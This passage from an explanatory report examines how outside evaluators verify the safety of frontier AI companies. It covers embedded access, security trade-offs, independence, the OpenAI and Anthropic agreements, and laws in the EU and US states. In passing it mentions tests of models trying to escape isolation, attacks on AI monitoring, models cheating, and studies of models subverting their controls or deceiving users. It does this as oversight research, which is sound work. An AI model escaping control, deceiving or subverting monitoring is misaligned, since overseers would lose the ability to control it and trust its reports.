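Embedded assessments combine most of these kinds of access. In the design by Charnock and colleagues, evaluators normally work in the company's offices and have about the same access as employees who assess risks. They test systems directly, question staff and read internal documents, then compare what they learn from each. If they ask for more, the company must provide it or give a specific reason for refusing.

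Charnock and colleagues would start with the risks from AI that companies use internally. Evaluators would examine three areas:

- Monitoring: whether the company notices harmful behaviour by its agents, and whether the alert reaches a suitable reviewer in time.
- Security controls: what agents can reach, and whether they can get out. Evaluators could tell a capable model to try to escape from its isolated environment.
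- Alignment: whether bad tendencies appear during training or use, and whether current methods for preventing them will still work on more capable models.

Evaluators would stay at the company permanently, because its internal systems change too often for them to keep up through occasional visits. Where that isn't yet possible, they would visit regularly, and also after a serious incident or a major change. Evaluators and the company would agree on the terms beforehand, including who controls the published report.

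A company could instead build a copy of its systems for evaluators to test remotely, but they would have trouble verifying its accuracy, and the company would have to keep it updated. Evaluators working on site can also follow up more easily when something looks wrong. Still, there is little evidence for embedding. When Charnock and colleagues published their paper in September 2026, they could point to only two short examples, METR's attack on Anthropic's monitoring and the Hugging Face inquiry. They knew of no embedded assessment of security controls.

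Other industries have much more experience with embedded inspectors. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission stations at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a federal bank regulator, keeps examiners permanently inside banks with assets over $500 billion. These precedents show that outsiders can work for years among dangerous materials and commercial secrets. They are weaker evidence that AI evaluators would succeed, because nuclear inspectors and bank examiners have legal authority and established rules. Embedded AI evaluators have so far worked by invitation and have no settled standard to apply.

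### What security costs the verifier

Companies have good reasons to worry about giving verifiers access. Anyone who steals a model's weights can run it without the company's safeguards, and each outsider with a password gives thieves another way into the company's systems. At least two frontier AI companies have had research secrets stolen, according to Brundage and colleagues.

To protect the weights, a company can keep them on its own servers and let evaluators run their analyses there. Casper and colleagues warn that the results can still reveal the weights if the company lets evaluators extract the wrong combination of numbers, so someone has to review unusual requests. This slows evaluators down, and if the reviewer works for the company, the company also learns what the evaluators are looking for. A neutral computing environment would avoid this by hiding the model from the evaluator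 and the test from the company. OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, has tried one with Anthropic and the AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

Secure rooms are a simpler solution. Evaluators can examine the model freely inside the room but can't take anything out. The European Central Bank's inspectors already work in lockable offices at the banks they visit, with read-only access to the relevant systems. The drawback is that AI evaluators have to travel, may not be able to use their own tools, and can't easily show the evidence to a colleague elsewhere who might spot a mistake.

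Company laptops further reduce the risk of theft, since the company can log what evaluators do and cut off their access. But the company may then learn what evaluators are investigating before they finish. Staff who want to report a problem may also hesitate to write to an evaluator on a device their employer monitors. A company could reduce these problems by letting only its security team see the logs and by giving evaluators a private way to talk to staff.

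Evaluators who work on site could leak more than model weights. They may overhear plans or learn research methods that a competitor would value, and secure laptops can't prevent that. Companies can vet evaluators, have them sign confidentiality agreements, and temporarily bar them from joining a competitor. Some senior US bank examiners have to wait a year before working for a bank they supervised. Casper and colleagues point out that ordinary employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly hire researchers from one another. Vetting and waiting periods also make it harder to recruit evaluators from an already small field. A company that can reject individual evaluators might reject the most critical ones, so it should have to give its reasons.

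Query limits protect against a different kind of theft. A competitor can train a cheaper imitation of a model from enough of its answers, and researchers have extracted training data through ordinary remote access. But evaluators need large numbers of queries to find rare failures, so these limits can cause a safety test to miss them. An evaluator working on site under supervision is much less likely to copy the model, so the company can allow far more queries there than over the internet.

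The remaining objection is that access takes up staff time. Engineers have to explain their systems, security teams have to supervise visitors, and lawyers have to check documents. Companies can save time by using standard contracts and having one employee coordinate the visit. But evaluators should be able to contact engineers directly, because a coordinator who handles all their questions may summarise an answer or send them to the most reassuring colleague. The staff time also looks smaller when compared with the losses from a serious incident. OpenAI said that the Hugging Face attack had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

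Even with these protections, companies will refuse some requests. Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors count a refusal against the company unless the company adequately justifies it, as financial auditors do when a client withholds records. This would be unfair if the company couldn't comply, which OpenAI said was the case with the deactivated model behind the Hugging Face attack. Companies could avoid such disputes by agreeing in advance to preserve any model involved in a serious incident until outside investigators have examined it.

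## What makes a verifier independent

A verifier with full access can still keep bad news to itself. It is independent to the extent that the company it checks cannot influence what it examines, concludes and publishes. Six questions bring out most of the ways a company could do so:

- Who pays the verifier? An evaluator that lives on a company's fees may go easy on it to keep the contract.
- Who selects it? A company can choose the mildest evaluator available, or reject the person most likely to find fault.
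- Who sets the scope? A company can steer the work towards questions it expects to answer well.
- Who can block or cut the report? The public learns nothing from a finding that the company has removed.
- Whom may the verifier talk to? Employees often know about problems that appear in no document.
- Who may later hire its staff? An evaluator who hopes to work for the company has a reason not to offend it.

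A verifier can do well on some of these and badly on others. For example, METR took no fee for its assessment of Anthropic's research, yet Anthropic could remove much of the evidence from the public version. Readers have to judge a verifier by the terms it works under because they cannot observe its honesty, though a verifier with poor terms may still be honest.

### The pollution audits in Gujarat

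The best evidence on how payment affects a verifier's independence comes from a two-year experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013). The state required certain polluting plants to hire an outside auditor each year to measure their emissions for the pollution regulator, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor.

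The researchers worked with the regulator and 473 plants. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

1. They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, whatever the audit found.
3. Independent engineers went back to a random sample of plants and repeated the measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

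Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter (soot and dust), when 59% actually did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives and not only from better auditors.

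Emissions from plants under the new system also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the largest cuts. Because the researchers introduced the changes as a package, we can't tell how much each one contributed. Random assignment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, which gave auditors a reason to fear being caught.

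An AI evaluator whose client can replace it faces the same temptation that undermined the old system of chimney inspections. The remedy is harder to apply to AI, partly because a second engineer can measure soot again, but nobody can look up a model's true risk to check the evaluator's judgement. As partial substitutes, a second team could repeat a sample of the evaluator's tests, or someone could plant a fault in a model and see whether the evaluator finds it.

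The plants also had to accept audits, and the regulator could punish them. Most AI developers invite their evaluators, and a company that was free to refuse might turn away a strict evaluator assigned by a fund. The cleaner air in Gujarat depended on plants expecting the regulator to act on a truthful report, and few AI companies have reason to expect that from any authority.

Unlike the auditors in Gujarat, who needed fees, several of the best-known AI evaluators take no money from the companies they evaluate. They do need access, which a company can withdraw as easily as a fee, so changing who pays would not remove that dependence.

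### Ways to pay and choose verifiers

With a pooled fund, every developer would contribute by a fixed formula and a separate board would hire the evaluators, so a company could not punish a harsh report by ending the contract. The United States has used a version of this since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which makes public companies pay a fee for the body that oversees their auditors, although they still pay their auditors directly. The cost would be modest. Based on Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a moderately deep audit, auditing ten companies every year would cost at least $10 million, about the whole budget of the American government's testing centre. The board is the weak point, because the largest contributors can threaten to leave if contributions are voluntary, and if the industry appoints the board, the conflict of interest moves from the evaluators to the board.

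Random assignment stops companies from shopping for a friendly evaluator, but it requires many evaluators who can do the same work. METR, for example, cannot replace SecureBio on a question about pathogens. If each subject has perhaps two or three qualified teams, a company would soon know them all and could build friendly relationships with them. A board could still choose by lot among the qualified teams, or rotate them every few years, after putting them all through the same security checks.

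Public funding makes evaluators independent of the companies but dependent on the government. The British institute shows that a state can pay for a large and technically strong evaluator. The American institute, which reports informally to the White House and has stopped publishing its research, shows how quickly a government can change what its evaluator does. A ministry that wants AI investment may also dislike an alarming report as much as a company would. A multi-year budget and a legal duty to publish would help with both problems.

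METR relies on donations, which carry a different risk. Many donors to AI safety organisations already worry about catastrophe, so an evaluator may raise funds more easily after a frightening report than after a dull one. This hardly discredits METR, which has repeatedly agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, but it is a reason to want evaluators with different sources of income.

Disclosure is the cheapest remedy and the easiest to introduce, since it needs no new fund or board. It helps readers judge how much to discount a report and can embarrass a company into offering better terms, but it does not remove the conflict of interest. Under Gujarat's official system, plants openly paid their auditors, and the auditors still reported false readings.

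### How dependence on access has shaped METR's work

METR discloses more about its own dependence than most evaluators do. OpenAI had to approve METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI evidently did not remove everything embarrassing, since the post described how often the model cheated. But readers see only approved posts, so they would not know if a company had blocked one.

For its Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, METR gave Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI the right to withdraw without METR telling the public. If five companies join such an exercise and the one with the worst monitoring leaves after reading its private results, the published report will make the industry look better than it is, even though it contains nothing false. Even if no company leaves, an evaluator that wants all five to stay has a reason to soften what it writes about the worst one. METR acknowledges that its relationships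 with the companies affected some of its choices.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack came under similar pressure. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, METR and Redwood Research changed the structure, emphasis, clarity and tone of their report in response to OpenAI's comments, and OpenAI redacted non-public information. The two organisations said that nothing else important to their conclusions had been removed, and they stood by their findings. They also said that what they wrote and redacted was influenced by the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident, a concern that can affect a report even if the developer makes no threats.

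METR and Redwood Research accepted tighter terms for their test of OpenAI's internal monitoring, which began on 21 July. OpenAI had someone accompany the researchers on site and supplied computers that could not leave the building, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary from which OpenAI could remove sensitive information. The evaluators could not independently disclose any such removals. OpenAI told them it had repaired the flaws affecting its live safeguards, but they had not checked the repairs.

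These compromises are defensible. If METR had insisted on full control, OpenAI might have kept it out, and neither the public nor OpenAI would have learned about the flaws. Terms can also improve as the two sides come to trust each other. METR expected later evaluations to be more transparent, and by November OpenAI had agreed to let two other evaluators explain how redactions affected their work. But an evaluator who accepts poor terms in the hope of better ones later makes it easy for the company to delay, because the company decides whether to improve them.

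### The AEF-1 standard

The AI Evaluator Forum, an association of evaluation organisations, published AEF-1 to set minimum requirements for outside evaluators' independence, access and transparency. The standard covers the conditions under which evaluators work, whereas the STREAM checklist described earlier covers how to report the test itself. A report can meet one but not the other. For example, an evaluator could describe every question and score in a biology test without mentioning that the company had chosen the questions.

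The standard helps most when an evaluator publishes its terms alongside its findings. In *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce promises to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work in its final report. If other evaluators do the same, readers can compare the terms OpenAI gives Transluce with those Anthropic gives METR, and a company that offers worse terms than its rivals will find it harder to present those terms as normal.

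A shared minimum also strengthens evaluators in negotiations. A small non-profit that asks OpenAI for the right to publish may seem less difficult if it can cite a standard its whole field has adopted. This works only as long as evaluators turn down work that falls short of the standard, because AEF-1 is voluntary and a company can look for a less demanding evaluator. A company can also reasonably object that evaluators wrote the standard in their own interest, since they gain from wider access and fewer restrictions whether or not the public does.

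The forum's open letter on embedded evaluators calls for more than AEF-1 does, including protection from retaliation. Reuters reported that more than 200 researchers had signed it by October, among them Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI.

### The September pledges and the dispute over publication

Amodei proposed embedded evaluators on 12 September 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same day that his company would follow, and pledged "employee-like access". Amodei said evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI said a few days later that they should have "editorial independence".

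OpenAI soon published four areas for assessment and seven principles, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*. One principle gives companies time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them, as security researchers have long done for software makers. Companies can use this period to block a report if it has no fixed end, or if it also applies to findings that attackers cannot use, such as a misleading claim in a system card.

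Apollo Research welcomed the pledges but warned in September that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators got too little access or money, or if companies ignored their findings.

In private, the companies asked for more control than the pledges implied. Reuters reported on 13 October, citing two people familiar with the talks, that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict editorial control over what embedded evaluators could publish. By 8 October, Anthropic's position appeared to have shifted in its talks with some evaluators. The companies feared that evaluators would take secrets to competitors, and one proposal was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

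Both companies disputed part of this account. Anthropic said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and publications, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it was not asking to approve the full text of reports, but would redact confidential information and let evaluators disclose whether it had made major redactions. Reuters had also seen a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent.

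A company and an evaluator can both agree to "editorial independence" but mean different things by it. If the company may delete anything confidential and decides what counts as confidential, it can control what evidence the evaluator publishes without having to approve the text. The evaluator then controls only its own opinions. Letting a neutral person overrule redactions would reduce the company's control, and so would defining "confidential" to exclude safety results.

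Anthropic's distinction between old and new evaluators is also awkward. Although a company has some reason to be careful with people it does not know, new evaluators have the most to gain from pleasing it, and they will learn during their first reports which findings cause trouble. If the company then drops its right of approval, that may be because the evaluator has learned to avoid those findings.

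This probably affects Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business and the first embedded evaluator Anthropic announced. Anthropic named it in September, before the two companies had settled what Faculty could see or how it would report. Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that independence and transparency were "critical". Faculty brings staff and commercial experience that small non-profits lack, but its parent has another interest in Anthropic's success. Accenture and Anthropic announced a partnership in December 2025, under which Accenture planned to sell services built on Claude and train about 30,000 staff to use it. A damaging report by Faculty could therefore hurt a product that Accenture sells. METR, which also works inside Anthropic, doesn't sell services built on Claude.

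### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI linked them to the White House accord, in which it had agreed to independent assessments of its safety controls. The agreements cover different subjects and have different terms.

Apollo Research has the longest assignment with a stated length. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI studying whether models try to subvert their own alignment or the controls on them. If all six work full-time, that is 24 person-months, nearly four times what METR spent on its autumn assessment of Anthropic. The team will ask whether training encourages subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it has happened in internal use, and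 whether the models' reasoning would reveal it. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which relays a TechCrunch report, adds that the team will see relevant code, datasets and the rewards models received in training, and can question copies of the models saved during training. OpenAI limits the team's work and access to agreed claims, models and periods.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards a model for doing tasks well. It can question copies of the model from different stages of the run and read records of the model's behaviour and of OpenAI's monitoring. METR sets its own priorities within that run. It had proposed a much broader survey, and OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the agreed scope is "less expansive". The two have agreed only in principle to a second assessment,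 which would examine OpenAI's monitoring.

Transluce will spend six weeks from early December examining how well OpenAI's own alignment tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. It will have access to a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and to their full chains of thought. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. The two organisations intend to do a longer assessment in early 2027.

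Goodfire will analyse the internals of models during training to find and correct faults. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may make the models safer, and Goodfire may be the best company to do it, but it is closer to engineering than to verification, and a company that helps to correct a model is not an independent verifier of it.

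The table applies the six questions to the agreements at both companies. The judgements in the last column are inferences from the terms of those agreements, because most of the work has not yet produced a report.

| Question | Terms | How far they protect the verifier |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | METR took no fee from Anthropic but used free tokens. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, which covers its computing, devices and workspace. | Well against pressure over fees, but the company still controls the resources |
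| Who selects? | Each company chose its own evaluators. OpenAI also approves the individual Transluce staff. | Poorly, since a company can avoid its harshest critics |
| Who sets the scope? | The company and the evaluator agree on it. METR sets its own priorities within one OpenAI training run. | Partly, since an evaluator can follow surprises only inside the agreed area |
| Who can block or cut the report? | Both companies can have non-public information redacted. METR, Apollo and Transluce can say when this affects their conclusions. Transluce cannot publish results on models used only internally. | Partly, since readers learn that evidence is missing but cannot see it |
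| Whom may it talk to? | METR interviewed about 15 people for its Anthropic assessment, with some topics excluded. Apollo may talk to employees whom OpenAI has approved. | Poorly at OpenAI, somewhat better at Anthropic |
| Who may hire its staff? | OpenAI's protocols cover conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods. | Depends on the length of the period and on who enforces it |

The rule on internal models is the most troubling of Transluce's terms. If Transluce finds that an internal model deceives its users and that OpenAI's tests missed this, Transluce will not tell the public. The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete report, and can also hear complaints from Transluce directly. This is better than reporting only to the staff whose work is criticised, because the committee has real authority. But outsiders would learn of the problem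 only if the committee or the company chose to tell them.

Apollo Research has better redaction terms than METR had for its monitoring test in the summer. OpenAI can remove confidential information, even when it is evidence for a conclusion, but it cannot remove information simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, a right it calls an essential part of the agreement. The limit on OpenAI's redactions is hard to enforce, though, because damaging evidence about a model is nearly always confidential as well, and OpenAI can truthfully give confidentiality as its reason.

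### Whether OpenAI kept its promise

The access does not match Altman's pledge. Transluce, one of the assessors, writes that what it will have "is not comparable to" employee-level or employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that the assessors had very narrow scopes and that none of them could read the Slack messages OpenAI staff send each other. She is quoted in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), an NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio.

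OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation has no established standards yet, and that it expects to deepen these relationships and wants to help develop good practice. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said they would have deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use. Both statements can be true while the pledge remains unfulfilled, because an assessor with deep access to one training run cannot follow a problem from a training record to a colleague's message to the manager who dealt with it, as an ordinary employee can.

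OpenAI could reasonably refuse to give assessors full access to its Slack. Staff write carelessly there about illness, colleagues and unreleased products. If outsiders could read it, staff would write less and might move the useful conversations elsewhere. OpenAI could instead let assessors search the channels that concern safety, or ask a third person to retrieve messages on a specified subject. Either would give assessors some chance of finding things nobody thought to tell them.

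Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) argues that in a truly independent investigation, OpenAI would not have the final say on much of what assessors examine, or set different terms for each assessor. (The magazine's publisher is suing OpenAI.) The first objection is sound. The second is weaker, because someone checking a training run needs different records from someone checking a set of tests. Unequal terms would matter if OpenAI gave the most lenient assessors the best terms, but nobody has shown that it did.

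A more serious gap, Mowshowitz points out, is that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. They cover models, training and monitoring, so if a manager overruled the safety team to meet a release date, all four assessors could do excellent work and never learn of it. He still welcomes the agreements because OpenAI chose credible partners and signed voluntarily. He also quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode, who considers them a reasonable first step.

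### Talking to employees

Mowshowitz also quotes rules that bar Apollo from publishing anything based on a conversation with an OpenAI employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells an evaluator that the monitoring of Heron, the imaginary model used earlier, was switched off for a week, and the company declines to confirm it. If the evaluator can find the gap in the monitoring logs, it can publish the finding anyway. If its agreed access doesn't include the logs, it can publish only that the company declined to confirm a statement about monitoring. Readers would have reason to suspect a problem, but they would not know how long the gap lasted.

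The rule exists because employees can be mistaken or hold a grudge, and one person's recollection is weak evidence for a serious accusation. Journalists look for a second source for the same reason, but that source does not usually have to be the accused party.

OpenAI also decides which employees Apollo may approach, although Apollo can suggest names. If anyone else at the company contacts Apollo, it must tell OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio. That makes it nearly impossible for those employees to raise a concern in confidence. If one of them believed that her manager had hidden a problem, Apollo would have to tell OpenAI before discussing it with her. Von Arx said that employees "help you find your blind spots". A company that picks the employees will tend to pick people who share its blind spots. OpenAI says that assessors can ask to speak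 to people who are not on the approved list.

An approved list does protect the people on it, because they know they may talk. That matters at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, around the beginning of October after they dealt with outside organisations. They say the company punished them for speaking out about safety or for working with outsiders, which OpenAI denies.

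Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face inquiry. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that the company told him, orally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). He denied ever sharing the company's intellectual property. The trio's open letter, quoted in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), says he removed sensitive details from documents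 before sharing them.

OpenAI said a thorough investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after 'significant breach of trust'*, described a "significant breach of trust" that went beyond what their letter mentioned. OpenAI also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns, generally kept employment matters private, and was finalising its contracts with outside assessors.

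Outsiders cannot tell who is right. The three researchers' accounts agree, but each researcher has a personal stake. Mowshowitz accepts in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that OpenAI may have good legal reasons to withhold the details, but he notes that most outsiders who discussed the case believed the researchers, partly because of how the company had treated earlier critics. Even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for the firings, its remaining staff do not know them. An employee deciding how frankly to answer an assessor will remember that the person who dealt with METR lost his job, reportedly over how he handled those dealings.

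The letter asked OpenAI to keep its promise on embedded evaluators, preserve the ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its researchers and outsiders. It also asked for written rules on how employees may work with outside safety organisations. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. The November agreements supply some rules, but Korbak was not satisfied and called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back".

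A better rule would let any employee speak to an assessor about safety, forbid retaliation for doing so in good faith, and name the few subjects that are off limits. OpenAI could still punish someone who passed on secrets unrelated to the assessment, but it would have to show the assessor or the board committee what the person had done, so that someone outside management could judge whether that was the real reason for the punishment.

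### Who may hire the evaluators

People often move between evaluators and AI companies. When Korbak and Balesni led the influential paper *Chain of Thought Monitorability* in 2025, Korbak worked at the British government's institute and Balesni at Apollo Research. Both later joined OpenAI. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, moved in the other direction. These moves spread knowledge, and the companies' safety teams would be weaker without them. But an evaluator who may soon apply to OpenAI, which pays far more than a non-profit can, has a reason to avoid displeasing the company.

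Companies can also buy a verifier outright. According to Mowshowitz, The Information reported that OpenAI had considered acquiring Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire wants to stay independent, but a future offer would still put its owners in a difficult position if they were about to publish something damaging to the bidder.

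The usual remedy is a cooling-off period, during which someone who has checked a company may not work for it. Under American law, an accounting firm generally cannot audit a public company if one of the company's top financial officers worked for the firm on the company's audit in the previous year. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists cooling-off periods and disclosure of conflicts of interest among its protocols.

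One measure discussed in October to prevent leaks to competitors would have barred an evaluator embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. That protects secrets, but it makes the evaluator more dependent on a single host and prevents the same person from comparing how two companies handle the same problem. To protect the public's interest, the restriction should apply first to jobs at the company the evaluator has just assessed. A pooled fund could make recruitment easier by paying evaluators while they wait to take such jobs, as some employers already do for departing staff they stop from joining a rival.

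## What laws and voluntary agreements require

No American law yet requires OpenAI to have outside assessors, so it could set most of the terms for the ones it used. Laws on frontier models can impose four duties, which people often confuse: testing a model, publishing something about the tests, reporting to a government, and letting an outsider check the work. A law can impose one of these without the others. For example, a company may have to send a government a summary of its risks that the public never sees, or publish a safety framework that commits it to very few tests.

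### The EU's AI Act and code of practice

Of the laws described here, only the EU's AI Act directly requires companies to test their models. Article 55 covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if training it took more than 10^25 calculations. The company must evaluate such a model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The company must also reduce the risks it finds, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

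These duties have applied since August 2025, but the European Commission could not impose fines for breaking them until August 2026. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. Companies that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the Act, and others must show it another way. In 2025 Meta declined to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. That chapter requires companies to assess the risks of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

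The duty to use outside evaluators comes from the code, not from the Act itself. Appendix 3.5, which Charnock and colleagues quote, requires signatories to "ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations". A company may skip this in two cases:

- The model is "similarly safe or safer" than one whose risks the company has already assessed and accepted. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, create no materially different dangers, and have no known features that would increase the risk.
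- The company cannot find a qualified evaluator despite looking early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

A company's most capable new model should rarely qualify for the first exception, because it will usually beat its predecessor on some dangerous ability. The exception suits smaller and cheaper versions. But it relies on benchmarks the company runs itself, and tests that fail to draw out a model's full abilities could make it look as safe as the old one when it isn't. The second exception could matter more, since qualified evaluators are scarce. A company could also make its search for an evaluator fail by offering terms that no serious evaluator would accept.

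Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed report on each model, including the test results, random samples of what the model was asked and how it answered, and any available reports by outside evaluators. They need to publish only summaries of their safety framework and model reports, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They may leave out commercial secrets and details that would weaken their safeguards. The EU therefore requires companies to test more than the American states do, but to publish less.

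### California and New York

California's law, SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). Most of its duties apply to large frontier developers, which are companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 calculations and have annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a safety framework, according to the text reproduced by Counsel Stack.

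SB 53 lists subjects a company's framework must cover, including how the company sets and assesses thresholds for dangerous abilities, but it doesn't require any particular test. The company chooses what to promise in its framework and is then legally required to do it. A demanding framework therefore carries more legal risk for the company than a vague one.

The same weakness affects outside testing. The framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic's framework provides for evaluations by external parties "as appropriate", Google DeepMind's uses the same words, and OpenAI's promises to work with outsiders "when available and feasible". It would be hard to prove that a company had broken any of these promises.

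De's *California Enacts SB 53* describes two duties besides publishing a framework: publishing a report before making a new model available, and sending information to the California Office of Emergency Services. A large developer's report must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators were involved. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The company must also send the emergency office a summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months. The public has no right to see these summaries.

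Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. For each redaction, they must describe what kind of information they removed and justify removing it, as far as those concerns permit. They must also keep the unredacted version for five years. These explanations resemble the table of withheld evidence that METR published with its Anthropic assessment, except that no independent reader has to agree with the company's reasons.

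SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about a company's compliance with its own framework, but excuses statements made reasonably and in good faith. The attorney general enforces the law through civil penalties, as Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation* (2025) explains. The maximum of $1 million per violation is far below the EU's maximum, so a large company would probably worry more about bad publicity than the fine.

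New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. After amendments in 2026, it closely resembles SB 53, but it gives developers 72 hours to report incidents instead of California's usual 15 days. Its penalties reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups both laws with parts of the EU Act because all of them generally require developers to assess their own risks and disclose how they manage them.

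Two California bills from 2025, SB 813 and AB 1405, dealt mainly with the verifiers. Under SB 813, the state would have recognised private organisations that could certify AI developers, and certified developers would have gained some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill passed that year, and neither would have required developers to hire a verifier. Both addressed how to distinguish competent auditors from lenient ones, which SB 53 does not address.

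### Illinois and the annual audit

On 6 July 2026 Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which made Illinois the first American state to require annual outside audits of large AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers don't need a framework or an audit until a year later. Davis Wright Tremaine thinks the three states' laws are similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their models in all three.

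SB 315 requires each large developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit of compliance" with the section on frameworks and related duties. This is a compliance check, in which the auditor examines whether the company published a framework, followed it, and met the section's other requirements. The auditor does not have to run new tests on the model or decide whether it is safe.

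A company could therefore pass the audit even if no outsider had ever tested its models. If its framework provides for outside tests "as appropriate" and the company decided that none were, the auditor may have no grounds to object. But unlike SB 53, the audit lets someone outside the company read internal records and find out that staff skipped a promised test or ran it after the release, which readers of a system card would not learn.

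LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as setting rules for the auditor's access and for reporting, retaining and publishing the results. According to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026), developers must also send the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security regular summaries of the risks from internal use, and report critical safety incidents to that agency and the attorney general within 72 hours.

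| | EU AI Act and code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Providers of models trained with more than 10^25 calculations | Mainly developers with a model above 10^26 calculations and revenue above $500 million | Much as in California | Mainly large frontier developers |
| Applies from | August 2025; fines from August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
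| Duty to test | Yes, in the Act | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides | Only as the company's framework provides |
| Duty to publish | Summaries, where necessary to assess or reduce risk (code) | Framework; release report with a summary of results | Framework and release report | Framework, release report and audit results |
| Duty to report to a government | Serious incidents (Act); detailed model report (code) | Internal-use risks; incidents, usually within 15 days | Incidents within 72 hours | Internal-use risks; incidents within 72 hours |
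| Duty to accept an outside check | Outside evaluation, with two exceptions (code) | None | None | Annual audit of compliance |
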